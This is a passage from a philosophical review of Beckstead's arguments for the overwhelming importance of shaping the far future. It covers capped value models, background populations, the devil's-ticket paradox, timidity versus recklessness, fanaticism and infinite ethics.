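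A defender could apply the asymmetry to the child's overall prospects, so that a gamble with good prospects counts as neutral. Beckstead objects that it would then be neutral to do something that could turn out badly and could not turn out well. The reply also fails if each outcome would produce a different child, because then no single child has the good prospects. Discounting bad lives as heavily as good ones avoids the problem, but then creating a child in agony could be less bad than letting a living person suffer something much milder.

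### What a low weight leaves

Beckstead says that shaping the far future would still be very important if extra people got a weight of only 1%. On his cautious figures, the expected future would then be a million times as important as the last century, instead of 100 million times. But a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would be worth one century instead of 100, the same as doubling the value of this century. The future would still be very important, but reducing extinction risk would be worth more than that doubling only if the cut in risk were larger or the expected future were longer.

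The 1% figure also supports the argument much better on symmetric views. Suppose an asymmetric view gives good lives 1% weight and bad lives full weight, and the bad lives are as bad as the good ones are good. The future then has positive value only if fewer than one life in 101 is bad. Above that proportion, extinction would be better.

Someone who accepts the asymmetry can still consider the far future important. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, supposes that 10^16 people could live on Earth over the next billion years. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, it would affect about 31 billion future children, and preventing a quarter of those cases would spare nearly eight billion. If each additional life of suffering is no less bad than the one before, the stakes are still astronomical.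 The priority shifts from preventing extinction to preventing suffering, which fits Beckstead's broad thesis about trajectories much better than it fits Maxipok.

Beckstead does not claim to have refuted every person-affecting view. He leaves out views on which it is indeterminate whether adding a happy person is good or neutral, Christopher Meacham's proposal about who counts as extra, unpublished work by Ralf Bader, and Gregory Kavka's much-discussed slave child case. He expects most of his arguments to carry over. He also grants that a hybrid view could avoid all his problem cases, but predicts that it would still value humanity's survival, because giving extra people full weight yields the most plausible verdicts about extinction. This prediction depends on whether the intuitions behind those verdicts are reliable.

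### Whether each further age adds less

Under Period Independence, each additional good period adds the same value. On a diminishing value model, each one adds less than the last, but the total can still grow without limit, for example in proportion to the square root of the number of periods. On a capped model, the total has a ceiling. For example, if each good century is worth 99% of the one before, the total can never exceed 100 times the value of the first.

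The capped model comes from Temkin, who compared it to gymnastics, where even a perfect beam routine can add only a limited number of points to the overall score. But he rejects a cap on the value of further generations.

Beckstead tests the models with two stories about settling planets. In The Last Colony, civilisation has lasted a billion years, the sun is about to make Earth uninhabitable, and people can settle one more planet for another billion years. In The Very Last Colony, their descendants have already flourished for 100 trillion years and can add another billion. Under Period Independence, the two settlements are equally important. Intuitively, the first matters far more, which favours a cap or diminishing value. Beckstead suspects that this intuition comes from the bias about proportions found in the refugee-camp study, because the first settlement doubles the length of history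 and the second adds only a hundred-thousandth. He concedes that it would take more tests to show this.

A cap also has an unwelcome consequence in The Very Last Colony. If 100 trillion good years have nearly reached the cap, another billion years of good lives are worth almost nothing, and so are another 10^80. Settling the planet might even be a mistake, because there is always some chance of disaster, such as a plague that makes life there miserable, and success may add nothing to outweigh that risk. Under a diminishing value model, success always adds something, but it may be too little to outweigh the risk. Suppose further good periods count for 5% of their original value and bad ones count in full. A 90% chance of a period worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth −100 then have a combined expected value of 0.9 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5.

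Some people instead reach a cap by thinking that doubling the number of people alive today would add little value, and inferring that adding people later must also add little in the end. Beckstead compares The Last Colony with The Extra Colony, in which people settle a second planet while Earth is still habitable. The Extra Colony adds just as many lives but seems much less important, so perhaps spreading lives over time matters in itself. To test this, he imagines that the colonists travel in stasis for a billion years and arrive when nobody is left on Earth. If spreading lives over time mattered greatly, this delay would make settlement much more valuable, and it would be reasonable to accept worse lives for the colonists to get it. That is hard to believe. Relativity adds another difficulty, since observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant civilisations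 exist at the same time. Beckstead responds by raising his estimate of The Extra Colony's importance, because he is surer that The Last Colony matters.

### When a cap would defeat the argument

Beckstead accepts that his argument would fail on some models that cap value. Later generations might add little expected value if the cap were close after 100 million years, but a cap hundreds of trillions of years away might make no significant difference.

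The 99% model is clearly of the harmful kind. It caps the value of everything after this century at 99 times the value of this century, so a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth less than four days of this century. With Beckstead's 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, the same cut would match doubling the value of this century only if the cap allowed about a trillion years' worth of flourishing. Larger cuts in risk would need a lower cap.

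A diminishing value model weakens Beckstead's argument less if the value of further periods levels off. If that value never falls below 10% of its original level, the future loses at most 90% of its value. The model defeats the argument only if the value of further periods falls almost to nothing, fairly soon on a cosmic scale, and has not already fallen. If it has already reached its lowest level, the value of helping people today has shrunk by the same factor, so the comparison with the far future is unchanged.

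In Surprising Cosmology, a variant of the asteroid story, scientists prove that the universe is infinite and that there are many flourishing civilisations about 10^1000 light years away. World leaders conclude that deflecting asteroids matters much less than they had thought. Beckstead finds this as unreasonable as their reaction in Our Surprising History. He reports that most astrophysicists think the universe is that large, so the case has practical relevance. But if the discovery reduces the value of everything the leaders could do by the same proportion, it gives them no reason to spend the money on something else. It would change their choice only if they were weighing the good of the world against something whose value stays the same, such as their own interests. Someone might then be permitted to ignore the poor because the universe is large, which is a strange result.

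A defender of caps could count only what we can affect, but Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that this can set people with the same values against each other. Suppose two people each want the highest average welfare in the part of history they can still affect. The first can create either a person with welfare 0, who will be gone before the second chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will still be there. The second then adds either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the first creates the person at 0, the second will add the person at 6, for an average of 3 from the first's standpoint. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will add the three people at 5, because that gives the higher average, 3.5. So the first creates the person at −1 just to influence the second's choice, even though both would have preferred the person at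 0 followed by the three at 5.

### A universe full of life

The Aliens Objection caps the value that further lives can add within each period, instead of across periods. If the universe is full of intelligent life at every time when humanity might exist, then each future period is already close to its cap, and humanity's survival would add very little. Beckstead accepts for the sake of argument that the aliens exist but doubts the cap, since a cap within periods leads either to a cap across them or to treating space and time differently. Voluntary Extinction also seems just as bad after we imagine distant aliens.

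Beckstead distinguishes this from a practical version, on which other intelligent beings would use the resources we left behind to create an equally good future. Even someone who accepted all four of his assumptions would then have reason to consider extinction less bad. He dismisses this version because there is no reason to think any aliens are near enough to do this. If we found evidence of aliens nearby, the practical version would therefore be the greater threat to his argument.

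Tarsney and Thomas reach almost the opposite conclusion from the Aliens Objection. They study views on which the value of a world is not simply the sum of what each life contributes. Average utilitarianism is the easiest to follow. Suppose a background population of Z individuals, with average welfare c, exists whatever we do. Adding X people with average welfare a changes the overall average by

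X(a − c)/(X + Z).

If Z is much larger than any population we could add, the denominator is about the same for every option, so the options rank by X(a − c), the number of people multiplied by how far their average welfare exceeds c. This is critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each life is above or below a fixed level. Similar results hold for variable value views, on which a larger population adds less and less value up to a limit, and for several egalitarian views.

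The background population may well be large enough to matter. If 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time over the past 66 million years, and each lived ten years, there have been 6.6 × 10^17 of them. Tarsney and Thomas weight these animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using mice to represent all the other species, and still get about 2.3 × 10^13, more than a thousand times the present human population.

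They then compare securing a future of 10^17 people with welfare 2 to raising the welfare of ten billion people today from 1 to 1.5. Under average utilitarianism, securing the future is about twice as valuable if there is no background population. It is about 4,000 times as valuable with 10^13 background individuals at welfare 0, and about 40 million times as valuable with 10^20, which is close to the critical-level figure.

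So life elsewhere can make humanity's survival more important relative to present welfare. Whether survival is good or bad, though, depends on c. Nobody knows how well any aliens live, but if most of the background consists of alien civilisations whose members live better than our descendants would, adding our descendants lowers the average, and by the same arithmetic survival is enormously bad.

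Tarsney and Thomas also compare outcomes rather than chances of outcomes and leave risk to later work, which is a serious gap for capped models. On the 99% model, a long past reduces the value of this century and of every later century by the same factor. The future is therefore still worth at most 99 times as much as this century, and a large background doesn't strengthen the case for the one-in-a-million cut.

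### The Repugnant Conclusion

Adding up the value of good periods may seem to commit Beckstead to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the existence of some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If a period of barely good lives has some small positive value, enough such periods should outweigh any number of periods of excellent lives.

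Beckstead points out that his assumptions don't settle whether the barely good period has positive value. Under critical-level utilitarianism, lives below the critical level make things worse even if they are worth living. His assumptions also don't imply that many tiny values must add up to a huge one. Excellent periods could rank above any number of barely good ones, and enough excellent periods would still add up to enormous value. Both of these responses have implausible consequences, as does every other known response.

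Beckstead's assumptions rule out views on which further periods have diminishing value, including average views. This is less of a problem for his argument than it might seem, because Tarsney and Thomas show that with a large enough background population whose average welfare is zero or below, average and variable value views also imply that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding any given number of excellent ones. Strict person-affecting views do no better, since they give no reason to choose the excellent lives if everyone in both possible futures is extra.

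### The 2014 argument with less theory

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, Beckstead tried to avoid most of these disputes. He started from one of Parfit's cases, in which a community uses up its resources, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterward. This choice also changes who is born, so the later people, whose lives are still worth living, are not worse off than they would have been. Almost everyone thinks conserving the resources matters anyway.

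Beckstead added a Principle of Scale: other things being equal, ensuring that N people have better lives than whoever would otherwise have been in their place is N times as good as doing so for one person. If the future will probably contain a vast number of people and we can improve their lives, doing so outweighs any short-term benefit. The argument does not require that creating happy people is good, so it can appeal to people with person-affecting views if they accept the verdict about conservation. One commenter under the essay on the Global Priorities Project's argument noted that it should also appeal to people who care only about reducing suffering.

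The principle still rules out the idea that helping someone matters less when many others already live well. Beckstead had no argument that it holds for enormous numbers and said only that he saw no good reason for it to fail. He also said explicitly that the essay does not show that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. The argument therefore depends entirely on finding lasting improvements in the quality of life.

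## Tiny probabilities, fanaticism and infinite value

Risk Neutrality commits Beckstead to valuing long shots. His one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk adds 10,000 expected years, all of them from raising the probability of a 100-trillion-year future by only 1 in 10 billion. In chapter 6 of the dissertation, he tests this kind of reasoning and concludes that no moral theory deals plausibly with tiny probabilities of enormous value.

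### The devil's tickets

In The Devil at Your Deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life, which works with probability 0.9999. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.9999^2, or about 0.9998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.9999. After 10,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^10,000 years, which Beckstead says has about one chance in 20,000 of working, and you die shortly afterwards.

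That last figure is wrong. 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37, and many people would happily take a 37% chance of such a long life. The dissertation's .000045 is the value of 0.999^10,000. The error does not affect the argument, because the devil can keep offering trades. After 100,000 trades at the original rate, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) starts from a guaranteed year of life, lowers the probability by 0.1% each time and makes 50,000 trades. The last ticket works with probability 1.9 × 10^-22, which agrees with the paper's "less than one chance in 10^21".

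Each trade looks like a clear improvement. If you refuse one, and would still refuse it if the devil offered a million times as many years instead of ten times as many, you are timid. If you accept them all, you swap a near-certain good for almost certain death, and you are reckless. The argument works equally well if the first ticket is for a long and excellent life. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that when one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. Beckstead leaves this option to Temkin's work. He does not find it satisfying, but he thinks the paradox is a fair reason to take it more seriously.

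The problem would arise for any good of which more is better and much more is much better, so it doesn't help to say that extra years of life eventually become boring. The devil could instead offer more lives saved, or more time for civilisation to flourish.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, gives each outcome a number called its utility and ranks prospects by their expected utility. Suppose you can have an outcome with utility 100 for certain. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability p there is some outcome with a utility above 100/p, and a chance p of getting it is better than the certain 100. The theory is therefore reckless when utility is unbounded. An upper limit on utility makes it timid instead. If the limit is 1,000, a chance p of any outcome is worth at most 1,000p, so no prize with a probability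 below 10% can beat the certain 100.

Period Independence makes Beckstead's view reckless, while models that cap value are timid. If each further good period adds the same value, the total will exceed any limit given enough periods.

Beckstead originally wrote that bounded utility conflicts with Period Independence. In an online discussion of the dissertation, a reader offered a counterexample in which people's well-being is discounted exponentially by its distance from a chosen point in space and time. Each period still contributes independently of the others, but the total can't exceed a limit. At 5% a year, an endless run of equally good years is worth only 21 times as much as the first. Beckstead agreed, and said that he had probably been assuming Temporal Impartiality as well. His argument can't use this kind of discounting to avoid recklessness, because the discounting would make the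 far future unimportant. But anyone who cannot accept recklessness now has a reason to doubt Temporal Impartiality too.

The same reader suggested that each exact repetition of a happy period should count for less than the one before. If the number of different possible happy periods is finite, this might also limit total value. Beckstead said that a worked-out version would be a significant point in favour of the approach. The limit would presumably be very high, so this kind of timidity might not weaken his thesis much.

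### The price of timidity

Suppose that 10 trillion years of happy life is close to the upper limit of how good your life could be. A fair coin decides the outcome of each of these deals:

| | If it lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 1 | 10 trillion happy years | one miserable hour |
| Deal 2 | 10^80 happy years | two miserable hours |
| Deal 3 | 10 trillion miserable years | one happy hour |
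| Deal 4 | 10^80 miserable years | two happy hours |

Deal 2 offers 10^67 times as many happy years as Deal 1, but near the limit the extra years add almost no value, while the extra hour of misery still counts. So you have to prefer Deal 1, even though neither deal involves a tiny probability.

With a similar limit on how bad things can be, you have to prefer Deal 4 to Deal 3. You would accept an even chance of vastly more misery to get one more happy hour if the coin landed tails. Beckstead finds this harder to believe than the first result. You could limit only how good things can be, but then you would be reckless about suffering, and would accept any finite amount of certain misery to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger amount.

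Beckstead and Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, show that the choice between timidity, recklessness and circular rankings does not depend on expected utility theory. They also give a new argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would clearly be better if 99% of wins saved 10,000 lives and the other 1% saved 999. Now repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 steps, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody. If every step was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original, so the small loss of probability was worth accepting, contrary to a timid view of this kind.

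Even if utility is bounded, a long shot can sometimes be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the recorded history is true, the world's value is already near the upper bound, and a modest benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. So it could be better to choose a policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

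Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore tiny probabilities. A rule that ignores every sufficiently improbable outcome fails, because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, except to break ties. It still gives strange results near the threshold, where it treats a chance of creating 10^80 lives as no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

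This rule may damage Beckstead's thesis less than one would expect. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100,000. On his figures, the 100-trillion-year future has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the rule excludes only a tenth of that probability. A project that raises the probability by 1 in 10 billion keeps nearly all of its 10,000 expected years, because the rule applies to the probability of the long future, not to the probability that the project brings it about. Someone who applied the threshold to the project's effect on the probability would ignore the project altogether.

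### Wilkinson's and Russell's arguments

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes our choices depend on what exists in distant galaxies. Suppose a timid view prefers a chance p + q of n lives to a chance p of n + N lives, where p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n. Suppose also that, in the cases covered by p, n of those lives would exist in another galaxy whatever we did. We are then choosing between a chance q of creating n lives here and a chance p of creating N lives here. The larger chance of more lives is obviously better, but the timid view still ranks it lower because the total numbers of lives are the same as before.

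The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls "fanaticism", with a related argument about archaeology. His argument relies on the work on "stochastic dominance" in Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Given enough uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere, many gambles with higher expected value stochastically dominate safer options.

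In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Wilkinson's argument. A timid person considers a risky lottery no better than a safe one, then remembers how little they know about life in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky lottery dominates once they include the value of those ancient lives, so they must now prefer it. Yet if years of excavation told them exactly what had happened there, they would again consider the risky lottery no better, whatever the excavators found. Wilkinson thinks being reckless is less absurd than ignoring a judgment you know you would reach if you learned more.

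Russell replies that the principle behind this argument rules out recklessness. Recklessness implies that some gambles are better than any prize they can yield, such as a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a much better one, and so on without end. Suppose A and B are two independent gambles of this kind, with slightly better prizes in B. By stochastic dominance, B is better than A. But whichever prize B yields, that prize is worse than the unplayed gamble A. We therefore know that B will be no better than A once we learn its result, so by Wilkinson's principle B is no better than A now, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

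The principle that distant lives do not matter to local choices has a similar problem. Suppose lottery W creates 2, 4, 8, ... lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Two other lotteries, X and Y, depend on W's result and a separate coin flip. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number. On tails, X and Y swap. Taken separately, X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but every prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. If distant lives are irrelevant, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both combinations always create the same total number of lives.

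Limiting the principle to lotteries with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports recklessness, but Russell finds the limit hard to justify. His examples show that the intuition behind Our Surprising History, Beckstead's asteroid case, cannot hold for every kind of uncertainty. They don't refute the case itself, because the leaders in it learn a definite fact about the past. Russell leaves the question open. He also considers Tarsney's view that stochastic dominance is the only rule for comparing uncertain prospects. On that view, extreme long shots are neither better nor worse than safe options, so people would be permitted to pursue them for the sake of the far future.

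### From recklessness to fanaticism

Beckstead uses "fanaticism" for something more extreme than recklessness: ranking any chance of an infinitely good outcome above any chance of a finitely good one. For years of happy life, he derives it from recklessness like this:

1. Take any finite number of years n and any probability p above zero.
2. A reckless person prefers a chance p of some larger finite number of years, k, to n years for certain.
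3. Living forever is better than living k years, so a chance p of living forever is better than a chance p of k years.
4. By transitivity, a chance p of living forever is better than n years for certain.

A reckless person will give up on a particular finite prize if its probability is low enough, whereas a fanatic will pursue an infinite prize unless its probability is exactly zero.

If we really gave every infinite outcome a probability of zero, we should accept a bet that wins us a penny if we are right and costs us our life savings if we are wrong. If we instead treated all prospects with infinite expected value as equally good, so that none of them could guide our choices, going to heaven for certain would be no better than a one-in-a-million chance of going there.

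Beckstead is more hopeful that fanaticism would make little practical difference for now. If infinite value is achievable, our descendants will be better at achieving it than we are, so the best approach is to help them survive and flourish. He gives the analogy of someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants people to use them well someday. That person would do better to become a teacher than to try to design telephones.

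This fails if our descendants reach the limits of technology and become almost certain that infinite value is impossible. Fanatics would still spend nearly everything searching for it instead of building a utopia. Beckstead and Thomas add that even where fanaticism doesn't change what we should do, it changes the reasons. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value.

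### Uncertainty about morality

Choosing a timid moral theory may not be enough to escape recklessness, because nobody should be certain that it is correct. Suppose every theory you find at all credible ranks prospects by expected utility, and your overall ranking does too. Suppose also that you prefer one prospect to another whenever some of these theories favour it and none oppose it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your overall utility function is a weighted sum

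U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ,

in which every weight is positive. If one of the theories has unbounded utility, U is unbounded as well, unless theories happen to cancel out exactly. A one-in-a-trillion credence in total utilitarianism would therefore make you reckless, and fanatical if you allow for infinite outcomes. The argument does not depend on any particular way of comparing units of value between theories.

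Beckstead admits that few people should be certain of expected utility theory, so the first condition may not hold exactly. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a person could avoid the result by acting only on the theory they find most likely, but they would then ignore the other theories even when only those theories object to something. Beckstead and Thomas accept that the result may count against using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty. It seems at least as good a reason not to use the theory that way as it is to be reckless.

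### An infinite universe

Even someone who accepts fanaticism would have trouble comparing infinite outcomes. If history contains infinitely many periods worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1, the running total rises forever if we count two good periods for every bad one, and falls forever if we count two bad periods for every good one. In chapter 7, Beckstead lists several questions of this kind without trying to settle them.

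The universe may also contain infinite value already. If it does, and all infinite totals of the same order are equally good, nothing we do could improve it. A fanatic should therefore act as if the universe were small. Preventing extinction would then be much more important than smaller trajectory changes, because only survival could make the difference between finite and infinite value. If some infinite outcomes are better than others and each region's value counts separately, smaller changes matter again.

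Timid views have a similar problem, familiar from Surprising Cosmology, because an infinitely good universe leaves almost no room for improvement. Beckstead considers counting only what we can affect. The importance of the far future then depends on how high the limit is, as it does with capped models. If the limit is fairly low, small lasting improvements may become almost worthless, because they come in futures already close to it. This would favour Bostrom's focus on existential risk.

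Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are more optimistic. They compare outcomes by adding up the differences between them at each place where value occurs, such as a person. Suppose one outcome gives infinitely many people the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and another gives the same people 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are −1, +1 and +1, followed by zeros, so the first outcome is better by 1. If we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, we can ignore the rest, and the usual arguments for longtermism still work. Tarsney and Wilkinson admit that unlikely scenarios in which our actions have infinite effects remain a serious problem.

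An unlimited future also creates a problem for Temporal Impartiality. Russell's (2022) lecture *Problems for Impartiality* imagines dangerous matter that will eventually cause suffering on two planets, affecting more generations the longer it takes to decay. Burying it would spare one planet at random but delay and prolong the harm on the other. In every possible case, the same number of people suffer either way, so if it makes no difference when they live, burying it is no better. Yet burying it lowers everyone's risk: from 1/3 to zero for the first generation, from 2/9 to 1/6 for the next two, and so on forever. We therefore have to give up one of three principles: impartiality, the principle that an option whose outcome is sure to be equally good is equally good, or the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects. Russell is not confident that impartiality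 is the one to reject, but he thinks philosophers underrate the case against it.

### Using inconsistent principles "tastefully"

Beckstead has no solution to the paradox. He advises using his four assumptions to compare finite outcomes, and assuming that whatever is best for the far future is also best for achieving infinite value. If that is false and we have to weigh finite against infinite value, he would switch to a timid view. These rules can produce circular rankings, but he thinks it can be rational to use inconsistent principles "tastefully" when no consistent set does better. For example, physicists used Niels Bohr's model of the atom for more than a decade although they knew it was inconsistent, and mathematicians kept using Georg Cantor's set theory after finding contradictions in it.

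Beckstead also compares moral theories to software, which is most likely to fail on unfamiliar or extreme inputs and after crude patches. Infinite outcomes are both unfamiliar and extreme, so the comparison gives a reason to distrust a theory in these cases before we know what it implies about them. That makes it a better response than discarding conclusions because they are unwelcome.

However, the same reason applies to much of his main argument. The devil's tickets are all finite, and a 1-in-10-billion change in the chance of a 100-trillion-year future is also an extreme input. Beckstead lists existential risk and extreme long shots, alongside infinite value, as areas where nobody has properly tested our values. He draws the line at infinity partly because he finds fanaticism very disturbing and recklessness much less so, but this is an intuition about the kind of case where he thinks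 intuitions are unreliable. Physicists can also use experiments to find out where an inconsistent theory works, while Beckstead admits that ethics has few such checks.

His advice is reasonable for someone who has to act before philosophers solve the paradox, but it adds little support for the Main Thesis. The advice favours shaping the far future because it keeps, for finite cases, the assumptions that led to that conclusion. The thesis would be safer if it depended on less extreme probabilities, and it may do so, because it concerns what humanity as a whole should do. A large collective effort might cut extinction risk by one percentage point. On Beckstead's figures, that would make the 100-trillion-year future more likely by one in a million, a far better chance than the last ticket gives in Beckstead and Thomas's version of the deathbed case.
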